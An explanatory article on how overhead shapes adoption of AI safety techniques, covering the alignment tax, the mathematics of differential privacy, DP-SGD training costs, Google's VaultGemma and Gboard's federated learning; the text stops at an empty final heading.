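# How the cost of safety techniques affects whether AI developers deploy them

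## What protection costs, and how differential privacy works

Companies that build AI systems, and agencies that publish statistics about people, can choose among many techniques for preventing harm. Some limit what a system reveals about the people in its data. Others train an AI model to decline dangerous requests, or screen its answers before a user sees them. Companies that offer chatbots routinely train them on human judgements of which answers are better. But developers rarely train large language models (the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text) with differential privacy, although it gives a mathematical guarantee that few other protections can match. Why does one technique become routine while another that is equally sound stays mostly in research papers?

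Cost is a common explanation for why AI developers don't deploy some safety techniques. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that a technique that takes too much away from a model "might not see adoption". This is plausible but hard to test as stated, partly because "cost" covers several burdens that fall on different people.

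### Five kinds of overhead

Overhead is every burden that a protective technique adds to a system. The most visible is extra computation in training or in use, which the developer pays for and may pass on in prices. Delay affects users when a filter has to check each answer before they see it, and the developer when safety work holds up a release. Lost accuracy or capability affects users too, but it can also affect third parties who never chose the system, such as a town whose funding depends on a published population count. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, first affects the people who make those requests. Finally, the developer has to pay people to build, test and maintain the protection.

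A technique's overhead can be small in one of these and large in another. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions. The longest part of that training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (one such unit is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second), under 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 itself had taken. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, also counted human labellers, code and researchers' time in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the winter of 2022–23. His "pretty rough" guess was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. The whole process took about nine months the first time, though OpenAI later cut that to three by reusing data and code.

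Leike also explains how overhead could block adoption. Customers can easily switch to a competitor if the safer model has lost a capability they need, so he thinks even a 10% penalty might be prohibitive. A company without competitors would still lose some revenue, because a weaker model is worth less to its customers and every day of delay means lost sales. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely. Leike concedes that this is only a correlation. The products also differed in other ways; for example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion. Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold penalty could be acceptable for AI systems that do safety research inside a laboratory, because they have no customers to lose.

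Another problem is that the developer pays for protection that mostly benefits other people. The person whose medical details a model might repeat to a stranger is often not a customer of the company that trained it. Timing makes this worse. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* points out that before a launch, the developer thinks mainly about the faster rival and the chance that the precaution will prove unnecessary. The harm that the precaution would have prevented becomes vivid only after the launch.

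### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, sometimes called the safety tax, is the overhead of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page includes developer time, extra computation and reduced performance in this overhead. It describes a range from no tax, where there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum tax, where alignment makes the system useless.

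The idea began as a claim about development time, in a page that the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in February 2017 and that is now on the Alignment Forum. It compares two projects with the same ideas and computers, one careful and one that cuts every corner. Yudkowsky argued that the careful project would normally need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, because of ordinary engineering work such as extra modules, longer approval chains and deeper testing. One of his analogies is NASA, which wrote nearly bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line.

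The computer scientist Paul Christiano popularised the phrase "alignment tax". The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary is from a talk he gave in August 2019, where he described the tax as the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* page, Christiano saw two ways of dealing with it. People can find ways to pay the tax, for instance by persuading developers or helping them to coordinate, or researchers can reduce it.

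Once large language models existed, researchers could measure one part of the tax, lost capability, and the term narrowed to mean that. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed a long text of example conversations before each request to make their models behave helpfully and harmlessly. Small models then did worse on language and coding tests, while large ones did about as well as before. A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), also from Anthropic, reported "alignment bonuses", in which the two largest models improved on several standard tests after safety training. So the tax can be negative, at least on what those tests cover. The term's meaning is still changing, and *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it for how training a model towards one value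 shifts its behaviour on others.

Differential privacy leaves less room for a bonus of that sort, because the loss of accuracy is itself what protects people.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Removing names from data, or publishing only totals, protects people less than one might expect. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a simple attack. Suppose Mr X is in a medical database. An attacker asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both totals may cover thousands of people, but the difference between them shows whether Mr X has the trait.

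Differential privacy (DP) blocks this by requiring that a published result be almost as likely if any one person's data were left out. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006; the journal version is Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. In the form that most researchers now use, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible results,

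Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, so smaller values mean more privacy. If δ = 0, then with ε = 0.1, including a person's data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. The limit grows exponentially, so a result can become up to about 2.7 times as likely with ε = 1 and up to about 148 times as likely with ε = 5.

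The second number, δ (delta), allows for a small chance of failure. *Solo* (2021) suggests reading it as the probability with which the guarantee may not hold at all. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that picked one person at random out of n and published their whole record would satisfy the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it clearly isn't private. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, set δ to one in a hundred million.

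Differential privacy does not prevent every harm a study can cause. Dwork and Roth consider a smoker whose insurer raises the premium after reading a study showing that smoking causes cancer. The study has hurt the smoker, but it would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's record, so this is not a breach under differential privacy. The protection also depends on the privacy unit, which defines what counts as one person's data. If the unit is a single record, a person who contributed k records gets only the weaker guarantee of kε.

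### Noise, composition and the privacy budget

To meet the definition, a data holder usually adds random noise to the true answer. The amount of noise depends on the question's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the answer. A count has sensitivity 1. The sensitivity of a total of incomes is as large as the largest income allowed, so analysts cap each person's contribution before computing the total.

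Dwork and colleagues showed that drawing the noise y from the Laplace distribution is enough. This distribution is a sharply peaked curve whose density is proportional to e^(−ε|y|/s), where s is the sensitivity. One person can shift the true answer by at most s, and shifting the curve by s changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The typical error (the standard deviation) is √2 · s/ε. For a count with ε = 0.1, that is about 14 people, regardless of the database's size. DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network privately, likewise limits each example's influence and adds noise at every step of training.

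A single answer is rarely enough, and privacy losses add up. Under basic composition, k releases from the same data, each with guarantee ε, together have a guarantee of kε. A sharper theorem, which *Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) states, does better for long series. In exchange for a small extra failure probability δ′, the total becomes

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 each, basic composition gives a total ε of 10. The sharper formula gives about 5.8, with δ′ set to one in a million.

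Organisations therefore set a privacy budget, a limit on the total ε across all releases from the same data. Every extra table or query uses some of the budget, so a data holder who wants to publish more within it has to make each answer noisier. Differential privacy is a definition that many procedures can satisfy, some far more accurately than others, so better algorithms help, but they cannot remove the trade-off. Dwork and Roth describe a "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery", by which overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever technique the data holder uses.

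Dwork and colleagues call the privacy budget, ε, a parameter "chosen by policy"; the mathematics does not fix it. OpenDP, which keeps a public registry of real deployments, notes that there are few guidelines for choosing ε.

### A worked example: randomised response

The oldest differentially private method is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, four decades before differential privacy was defined. He wanted to get honest answers to embarrassing survey questions. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) explains that respondents can always deny that their recorded answer was the true one, yet the survey still yields good totals.

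Suppose each person answers a yes-or-no question with the help of a private random device, giving the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes (3/4) as from someone whose true answer is no (1/4). This ratio equals e^ε, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. If 1% of the population has the trait being asked about, a "yes" raises the chance that the person has it from 1% to about 3%. Repeating the question weakens the protection. Ten independently randomised answers have a combined ε of about 11, and ten "yes" answers in a row would be 59,049 times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no.

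Let p be the true share of yes answers. The expected reported share is 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4, which simplifies to 1/4 + p/2. To estimate p, the analyst doubles the reported share and subtracts one half, so if 45% report yes, the estimate is 40%. The doubling also doubles the random error. For a true share near one half, the standard error (the typical distance between estimate and truth) is about 1/√n with n people, compared with 0.5/√n in an ordinary survey.

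The table compares this with a second arrangement at the same ε, in which a trusted organisation collects the true answers and adds Laplace noise once, to the total. Errors are in percentage points and include sampling error.

| People | No protection | Randomised response | Noise added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

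Randomised response loses more accuracy because it protects people from the organisation that collects the data as well as from readers of the result. In both arrangements, a large data holder loses less accuracy than a small one for the same level of privacy. Randomised response adds about 1.6 points of error with 1,000 people, enough to make many comparisons unreliable, but only 0.05 points with a million, too little to affect most decisions. To match the accuracy of an ordinary survey of 1,000 people, the small organisation would need 4,000 respondents.

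This advantage holds only for questions about the whole population. If the million people live in a thousand equal towns and the question is about one town, the error under randomised response returns to 3.2 points. The University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* lists this among the method's open difficulties, because the method is designed to hide the contribution of small groups, including minorities.

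Engineering costs also favour organisations with large datasets, because a specialist does not cost less when the dataset is small. Damien Desfontaines, who worked on anonymisation at a large company, observed in the doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* that almost all well-known deployments of differential privacy came from organisations such as Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau, and asked whether only they could afford it. Desfontaines acknowledged that the sample might be biased, because smaller organisations have less reason to publish what they do.

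## Why training a language model with differential privacy is expensive

Google can afford specialists in differential privacy, and some of them have used it to train a language model from the first step. Sinha and McKenna (2025) announced the model in *VaultGemma* and called it the largest open model trained this way. It has one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary open model released nine months earlier, has 671 billion. On standard tests, VaultGemma does about as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its small size and weak results are mostly due to the training method, DP-SGD, and especially to the noise that DP-SGD adds.

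### One step of DP-SGD

A language model learns by predicting tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, a program takes a batch of example texts and measures the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. It then computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss. If a text strongly influences these steps, the model can memorise it and may later repeat it to a stranger.

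The simplest protection would be to train as usual and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, explain why this fails. Nobody has a useful limit on how far one example can shift the parameters over a whole training run, so the noise would have to cover the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the model. Their method, DP-SGD, limits each example's influence at every step instead:

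1. The program draws a batch at random. Each of the N training examples has the same chance, B/N, of entering it, where B is the expected batch size.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shortening it if its length exceeds a limit C. A gradient g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length. A gradient five times too long shrinks to a fifth, and one within the limit stays as it is.
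4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every entry of the sum, and divides by B. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It updates the parameters with this noisy average.
6. A privacy accountant, a procedure that tracks the privacy budget, adds the cost of the step to the running totals for ε and δ.

Clipping limits each example's effect on the sum to at most C, just as capping incomes limits each person's effect on a published total. The noise then hides whether any particular example was in the batch. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has all the model's parameters and knows exactly how the developer trained it. This matters for open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

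Training takes thousands of steps, and each one uses up some of the budget. Random sampling helps, because an example has no influence on the steps that leave it out. Careful accounting helps too. Abadi and colleagues consider a run of 10,000 steps in which each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4 and δ is one in 100,000. The best general theorem available at the time gave an ε of about 9.34. Their own accounting method, which tracks the possible privacy losses in more detail, proved an ε of about 1.26 for the same run with the same noise. They also showed that, within a certain range, it is enough to make σ proportional to

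(B/N) · √(T ln(1/δ)) / ε

where T is the number of steps. Halving ε therefore doubles the noise, and so does quadrupling the number of steps.

### Why private training needs huge batches

A simple implementation of DP-SGD needs far more memory than standard training. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so one gradient for a billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Standard training keeps a single running total for the whole batch, but a simple implementation of DP-SGD stores a gradient for each example until it has clipped them all. For a batch of 1,000 examples, those gradients take up about 4 terabytes.

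The noise has a larger effect. Its size depends on C and σ but not on the number of examples in the sum, so averaging over a bigger batch makes it smaller. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report for a model with one billion parameters, gives a noise multiplier σ of about 0.614. Training adds noise to all one billion entries of the gradient, so the noise's total length is about 0.614 × √1,000,000,000, or roughly 19,400, times the clipping limit C. After division by a batch of 1,024 examples, the noise would still be 19 times C, while the average of the clipped gradients, which carries everything the model could learn at that step, is at most C long. With VaultGemma's batch of 517,989 examples, the noise shrinks to about 4% of C.

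This comparison is rough. Noise partly cancels out over many steps, and a smaller batch would need a somewhat smaller σ because each example would be used less often. But these effects are far too small to offset a batch 500 times smaller.

Diluting the noise with a larger batch takes more computation, since every example in the batch needs its own pass through the model. In ordinary training, enlarging the batch beyond a certain point helps little, so developers can use the computation for more steps or a larger model instead. They have less freedom to do this in private training.

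### What the scaling laws show

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to divide it among model size, batch size and the number of training steps. For ordinary training, researchers have scaling laws that predict the loss for each way of dividing the computation. McKenna and colleagues worked out scaling laws for training with differential privacy. They trained versions of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. They tried 18 levels of noise, as well as no noise, and trained for up to 128,000 steps.

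Training every combination of settings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a batch of 1,024 examples in all the main experiments and calculated what larger batches would have achieved. They assumed that noise and batch size affect the loss only through their ratio. When they checked this, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss than larger ones at the same ratio, and the researchers could not explain why, so the general pattern is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

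The best model under differential privacy was typically at least ten times smaller than without it. For a training run of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion in ordinary training. Private training also needed far more text per parameter. A common rule for ordinary models is 20 tokens per parameter, but for ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that a good ratio was usually between 1,000 and 100,000.

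A developer who followed the rules for ordinary training would therefore waste most of the computation. McKenna and colleagues compared their recommended settings with three plausible alternatives, each using 10¹⁹ operations and data from 10 million people. The recommended settings matched the results of the best alternative with a fifth of the computation. They matched the alternative closest to ordinary practice, a large model with a small batch, with less than a hundredth. These savings are relative to private training with badly chosen settings, and private training still takes more computation than ordinary training.

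They also found that with differential privacy, more computation nearly stops lowering the loss at a point that depends on the amount of data and on ε, whereas in ordinary training it keeps lowering the loss even at very large scales. This result matters more for a company with a large budget. The table gives their estimates of that point for ε = 1, when each person contributes one text of 512 tokens.

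| People in the data | Operations after which the loss barely falls | Loss at that point | Best model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 7.28 | 4.6 million |
| 1 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 5.89 | 4.6 million |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.73 | 17 million |
| 100 million | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.26 | 130 million |
| 1 billion | 8.5 × 10²² | 1.36 | 330 million |

A loss of 3.73 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 42 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 1.36, it is choosing among about four. So a hospital group with a million patients could not train a good private model on its own records alone, however many chips it rented. It would need data from more people or a larger ε. One can partly substitute for the other. In the same estimates, 10 million people with ε = 16 give a loss of 2.15, close to the 2.26 for 100 million people with ε = 1.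 Researchers disagree about how large ε can be before the guarantee loses its value.

Given these results, differential privacy works best for small models trained on data from very many people, such as those in Google's keyboard app, Gboard. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

### VaultGemma

Google used a refined version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma. The model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction, which suggests that the approach also works for a larger, more modern model than BERT.

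The training ran on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips for 100,000 steps, with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. It achieved ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The chips could not hold half a million gradients at once, so each chip processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times before every update. This made room for 524,288 sequences (2,048 × 4 × 64), slightly more than the expected batch, and padding filled the empty places. Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens and used the computation this saved for larger batches.

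The total amount of text follows from these figures:

517,989 sequences × 1,024 tokens × 100,000 steps ≈ 53 trillion tokens

The dataset held 13 trillion tokens, so VaultGemma's training went through it about four times. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 2 trillion training tokens for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma processed about 26 times as many.

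The two models' training differed in more than privacy protection, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of privacy. Gemma 3 1B learned by distillation, in which a small model imitates the predictions of a larger one, so part of its ability comes from computation that went into the larger model. Its data was also a different mixture, with more languages. The chip counts are hard to compare too, because Gemma 3 1B ran on 512 chips of an older type. Isolating the effect of privacy would require two training runs that differed only in the privacy protection.

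Still, the extra computation did not buy equal quality. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that Google reports on four standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
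| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says that training with differential privacy now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma, its privately trained model, scores almost nine points below even GPT-2 on the HellaSwag benchmark, though it answers more trivia questions correctly.

VaultGemma scores only three points lower than Gemma 3 1B on social situations, but it answers fewer than a third as many trivia questions correctly. Differences in the training recipes may explain some of this unevenness, but one would also expect it from the definition of differential privacy. Many sequences in the training data illustrate how people behave at a party, while the answer to a trivia question may appear in only a few. DP-SGD limits the influence of any few sequences, whether they contain an obscure historical date or somebody's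 phone number.

### Models that get rare facts wrong

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that privately trained models tend to make up false claims about facts they have missed, which is a bigger problem than saying nothing about them. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an ordinary model with six billion parameters, by giving it a shorter round of further training on Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI products and related topics that GPT-J could hardly have known about. They then asked each version of the model to write articles on these topics and used another language model to check the claims against Wikipedia.

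Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims about AI topics were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original GPT-J, with no fine-tuning, scored 32.9%, so at ε = 8 the model seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics. The differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged by topic. But human checkers saw the same tendency. In articles the automatic check had rated mostly correct, they found support in the source for 54% of the claims by the model trained without differential privacy and 32% of those by the model trained at ε = 16.

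Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the private models spreading their probability over more candidate words, including wrong ones. They also found that VaultGemma was less accurate than the ordinary Gemma models, and that the damage was worse when developers used differential privacy from the start of training than only for fine-tuning.

This drop in factual accuracy is easy to overlook because researchers often judge private models by perplexity, a version of the loss that measures how well a model predicts text in general. In the experiments on science topics, the private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary model but were less accurate about facts.

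### What a guarantee for one sequence covers

VaultGemma's privacy unit is a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. With ε = 2, training on a given sequence can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely as it would be without that sequence, apart from a tiny allowance for δ. This guarantee applies to each sequence rather than each person. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so one person's details could be spread across many sequences that also contain details about many other people.

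Repetition weakens the guarantee further. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. Because the guarantee for k records is kε, seven copies have an ε of 14, which allows a result to become about 1.2 million times as likely. This is a worst-case limit, and the real effect may be much smaller, but a limit that high guarantees very little. Sinha and McKenna write that the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but they acknowledge that it will generally be able to provide a fact that appears in many. They recommend protecting whole users where the developer can tell whose data is whose, which is rarely possible with text from the web.

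Google gave VaultGemma, its model trained with differential privacy, the first 50 tokens of about a million samples from the training data and checked whether it continued each one with the next 50. It never did, even when Google counted near-copies. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text in similar tests.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi re-examined VaultGemma in 2026 using about 15,000 passages chosen to be easy to memorise. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model from the same family, and 10.7% for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

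On repeated text, differential privacy came with about 30% less memorisation. That figure is uncertain, partly because Gemma 2 2B is about twice VaultGemma's size and larger models tend to memorise more. Diwan and colleagues also had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not tell how often it contained each passage. In a second test, they sent the model 200 simple prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers matched real people, but the researchers say this does not prove memorisation.

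Neither test shows a breach of the guarantee, because the guarantee never covered repeated text. The results still matter to a developer deciding whether DP-SGD is worthwhile. Ordinary models are most likely to memorise text that appears many times, and DP-SGD would only partly protect that text while still having all its usual drawbacks.

### What better engineering can save

Some of the overhead comes from how programmers have implemented DP-SGD, and this part has fallen quickly. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Das, Kolling and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which private training took up to 20 times as long as ordinary training. Most of that delay is avoidable. McKenna and colleagues point out that clipping and noise need very little arithmetic compared with running the model, and the difficulty is handling so many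 separate gradients.

One solution, ghost clipping, relies on clipping needing only the length of each gradient. The program computes the lengths without storing the gradients, then goes through the batch a second time, giving less weight to the examples whose gradients were too long. This saves memory but repeats work. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repetition by combining separate operations inside the graphics chip, so that the program computes each gradient only once and moves less data in and out of memory.

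Wang and colleagues compared methods of training with differential privacy on the large version of GPT-2, processing one example at a time. Opacus, a widely used library that stores every gradient, needed 61% more memory than ordinary training and ran at 43% of its speed. Ghost clipping needed slightly less memory than ordinary training but ran at 46% of its speed. FlashDP used the same amount of memory as ordinary training and reached 89% of its speed, or 90% with Llama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. FlashDP clips the gradient of each layer separately instead of the gradient as a whole. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this gave comparable accuracy.

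The extra memory that ghost clipping needs grows with the square of the text's length. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi et al., 2026) estimates the magnitude of each gradient from a few random projections instead of calculating it exactly, so the memory grows only in proportion to the text's length. When used to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B on texts of 4,096 tokens, the method cut the peak memory for the largest type of layer by up to 40% and halved the computation.

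Estimating gradient lengths weakens privacy slightly. If the program underestimates a gradient's length, it clips too little, and that example gets more influence than the limit allows. The program must add more noise to compensate. In one setting with ε = 0.7, the noise multiplier rose from 4.07 to 4.35. At ε = 2 and ε = 9, accuracy was nearly the same as with exact clipping.

None of these methods reduces the noise that the guarantee requires. Even without FlashDP's remaining 10% slowdown, a training run as long as VaultGemma's would still have to process 53 trillion tokens. The experiments of Ullah and colleagues also show that noise can suddenly start to reduce accuracy. In sorting BBC news articles by topic, ordinary fine-tuning reached 95% accuracy and DP-SGD with ε = 2 reached 94%. With ε = 0.7, DP-SGD's accuracy fell to 67%, and the more efficient clipping methods reached between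 64% and 71%.

Developers can also somewhat reduce the noise needed for a given guarantee. Abadi and colleagues showed in 2016 that tighter accounting gives a much better provable guarantee for the same noise, and Google changed how it sampled VaultGemma's batches for a similar reason. More data would help too, but companies already train their largest models on much of the text they can get. McKenna and colleagues estimate that even a model with one billion parameters would ideally need data from a billion people, with ε at about 10. Without differential privacy, the same computation could train a model with about 20 billion parameters.

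### Cheaper substitutes

The results on news articles suggest that developers can avoid most of the cost by using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning on sensitive data. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, then has no privacy guarantee. By the time fine-tuning begins, the model has already learned the language and most of the facts it needs, so the noise can disrupt only what it learns during fine-tuning. McKenna and colleagues say this approach is often preferable in practice. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) uses it for a tool that suggests code to programmers.

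When developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Google warns in VaultGemma's technical report that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, since the model may already have memorised personal details during pretraining.

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it pretrains its main models with differential privacy. This is weak evidence that none does, because developers publish little about their training, but one that did would have reason to announce it as good publicity. Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy but did not make the method standard for the Gemma family. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind says it filtered certain personal information out of the training data and reduced the risk that the model recites its sources. According to VaultGemma's technical report,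 memorisation also declined from one ordinary Gemma model to the next as the architecture and training recipe changed.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, can also substitute for DP-SGD in fine-tuning. It trains only a small set of additional parameters, and developers use it mainly to save computation. Das and colleagues measured how well fine-tuned models could reproduce sensitive details, such as names and order numbers, from their training data. LoRA protected these details almost as well as DP-SGD did, with much less computation. But LoRA provides no ε, so nobody knows how well it would protect against an attack that the researchers did not try.

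## Where companies adopted differential privacy and where they did not

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for phones, suggests the next word, completes phrases and corrects typing errors. Google now uses differential privacy for every production language model in Gboard that it trains on users' data, and this adoption is the best documented of any consumer product. Nearly all the evidence comes from Google's own researchers, who had reason to present the work favorably. But they published detailed settings and results for individual models, including some that did slightly worse on one measure than the models they replaced.

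### How Gboard got a guarantee

*Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) reports that Google introduced federated learning in 2017 so that phones could train a shared model while the raw data stayed on each phone. In each round of training, a server sends the current model to many phones. Each phone trains it briefly on its owner's text and sends back only the change in the parameters. The server adds up these changes and updates the shared model.

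This does not stop the finished model from memorising what one person typed. In 2020, Google began to clip each phone's change to the Spanish model in Spain and add noise to the sum of the changes, much as DP-SGD does for individual examples. Researchers tested that model for memorised text with good results, but they could not prove a strong privacy guarantee. The usual proof for DP-SGD relies on random sampling, which the server cannot do because a phone joins in only while it is charging, idle and on an unmetered network.

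An algorithm called DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) removed this obstacle. The model's parameters at any point depend on the running total of the changes so far, so DP-FTRL arranges the noise to keep that total accurate. If training took 2,000 rounds and each round added fresh noise, the final total would contain 2,000 draws of noise. The first version of DP-FTRL instead groups the rounds into blocks of one, two, four, eight and so on, and adds noise once to the sum of each block. It can then compute any running total by adding at most 11 blocks. Each phone's change is included in about 11 blocks, so each block needs more noise than a single round would. Even so, if every phone takes part only once, the error in the total is about a quarter of what fresh noise in every round would cause.

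The guarantee depends on how often the same phone takes part in training, though no longer on random sampling. To limit repeat participation, Google put a timer on each phone that keeps it out of training for a day or more after it takes part. The guarantee covers everything one device contributes to a training run, whereas VaultGemma's covers a single sequence of text.

In February 2022, Google launched a Spanish next-word model with ε = 8.9 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes it as the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced formal privacy guarantee. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) lists ten languages or regional variants that used the same method, DP-FTRL, by February 2023. Later that year, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential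 Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had guarantees and that every future launch would need one. By early 2024 there were more than 30 such models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. In July 2025, *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) announced that Google had replaced the last models trained by federated learning alone.

### Why the cost was bearable

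The Gboard models that Xu and colleagues describe have between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters, while VaultGemma has a billion. For the same noise per parameter, the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is only about a twelfth as large in the largest of these Gboard models as in VaultGemma. Language models on phones typically have fewer than ten million parameters because they must respond quickly on limited hardware, according to *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024). Google did not make Gboard's models small for the sake of privacy.

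Gboard also has many users. Xu and colleagues compared training runs that used 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with runs that used 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The amount of noise per phone was almost the same, so the models were about equally accurate. The second setting had 13 times as much noise to hide any one person's contribution, but it also needed 13 times as many phones per round. Much of the extra computation took place on phones that were charging and idle.

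With more phones to choose from, the server can use each one less often. For the Portuguese model in Brazil, which drew on about 16.6 million phones, no phone took part more than three times in 3,600 rounds. In Portugal, with about 830,000 phones, some took part eight times in only 530 rounds. Xu and colleagues measured the resulting privacy with ρ, an alternative to ε that is also smaller when privacy is stronger. ρ was 0.45 for Brazil and 1.86 for Portugal.

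Pretraining on public web pages saved about 1,000 rounds of private training, and fewer rounds mean less privacy loss. Google later used large language models to turn web text into imitation phone conversations. Before private training, models pretrained on these conversations predicted the next word 22.8% better, in relative terms, than models pretrained on ordinary web text. Most of this advantage disappeared after private training on users' own text, though that training was faster. Xu and Zhang report that adapting small models to users' text still improved key measures of typing products by 3–13%.

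Better algorithms reduced the overhead further. A later form of DP-FTRL uses matrix factorisation to plan how the noise in one round cancels noise from earlier rounds. For the Spanish model in Spain, this change alone lowered ε from 5.37 to 3.42. In Brazil, Google also used more than 12,000 phones per round and let each phone take part at most twice, and reached ε = 0.994.

Yet Google's engineers used the older block method more often, because matrix factorisation needed much more memory. Matrix factorisation also lost much of its advantage if the engineers misjudged in advance how long training would take or how soon phones would return. Engineering overhead therefore slowed adoption even at Google, which had specialists and a method that gave more privacy for the same accuracy. By 2025 Google was using a version called BLT-DP-FTRL, after the buffered linear Toeplitz matrices that generate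 its noise. To produce the noise, a server has to store about four numbers for each model parameter, compared with hundreds or thousands for matrix factorisation. McMahan and colleagues found that BLT-DP-FTRL essentially matched matrix factorisation on privacy and accuracy.

### What happened to typing quality

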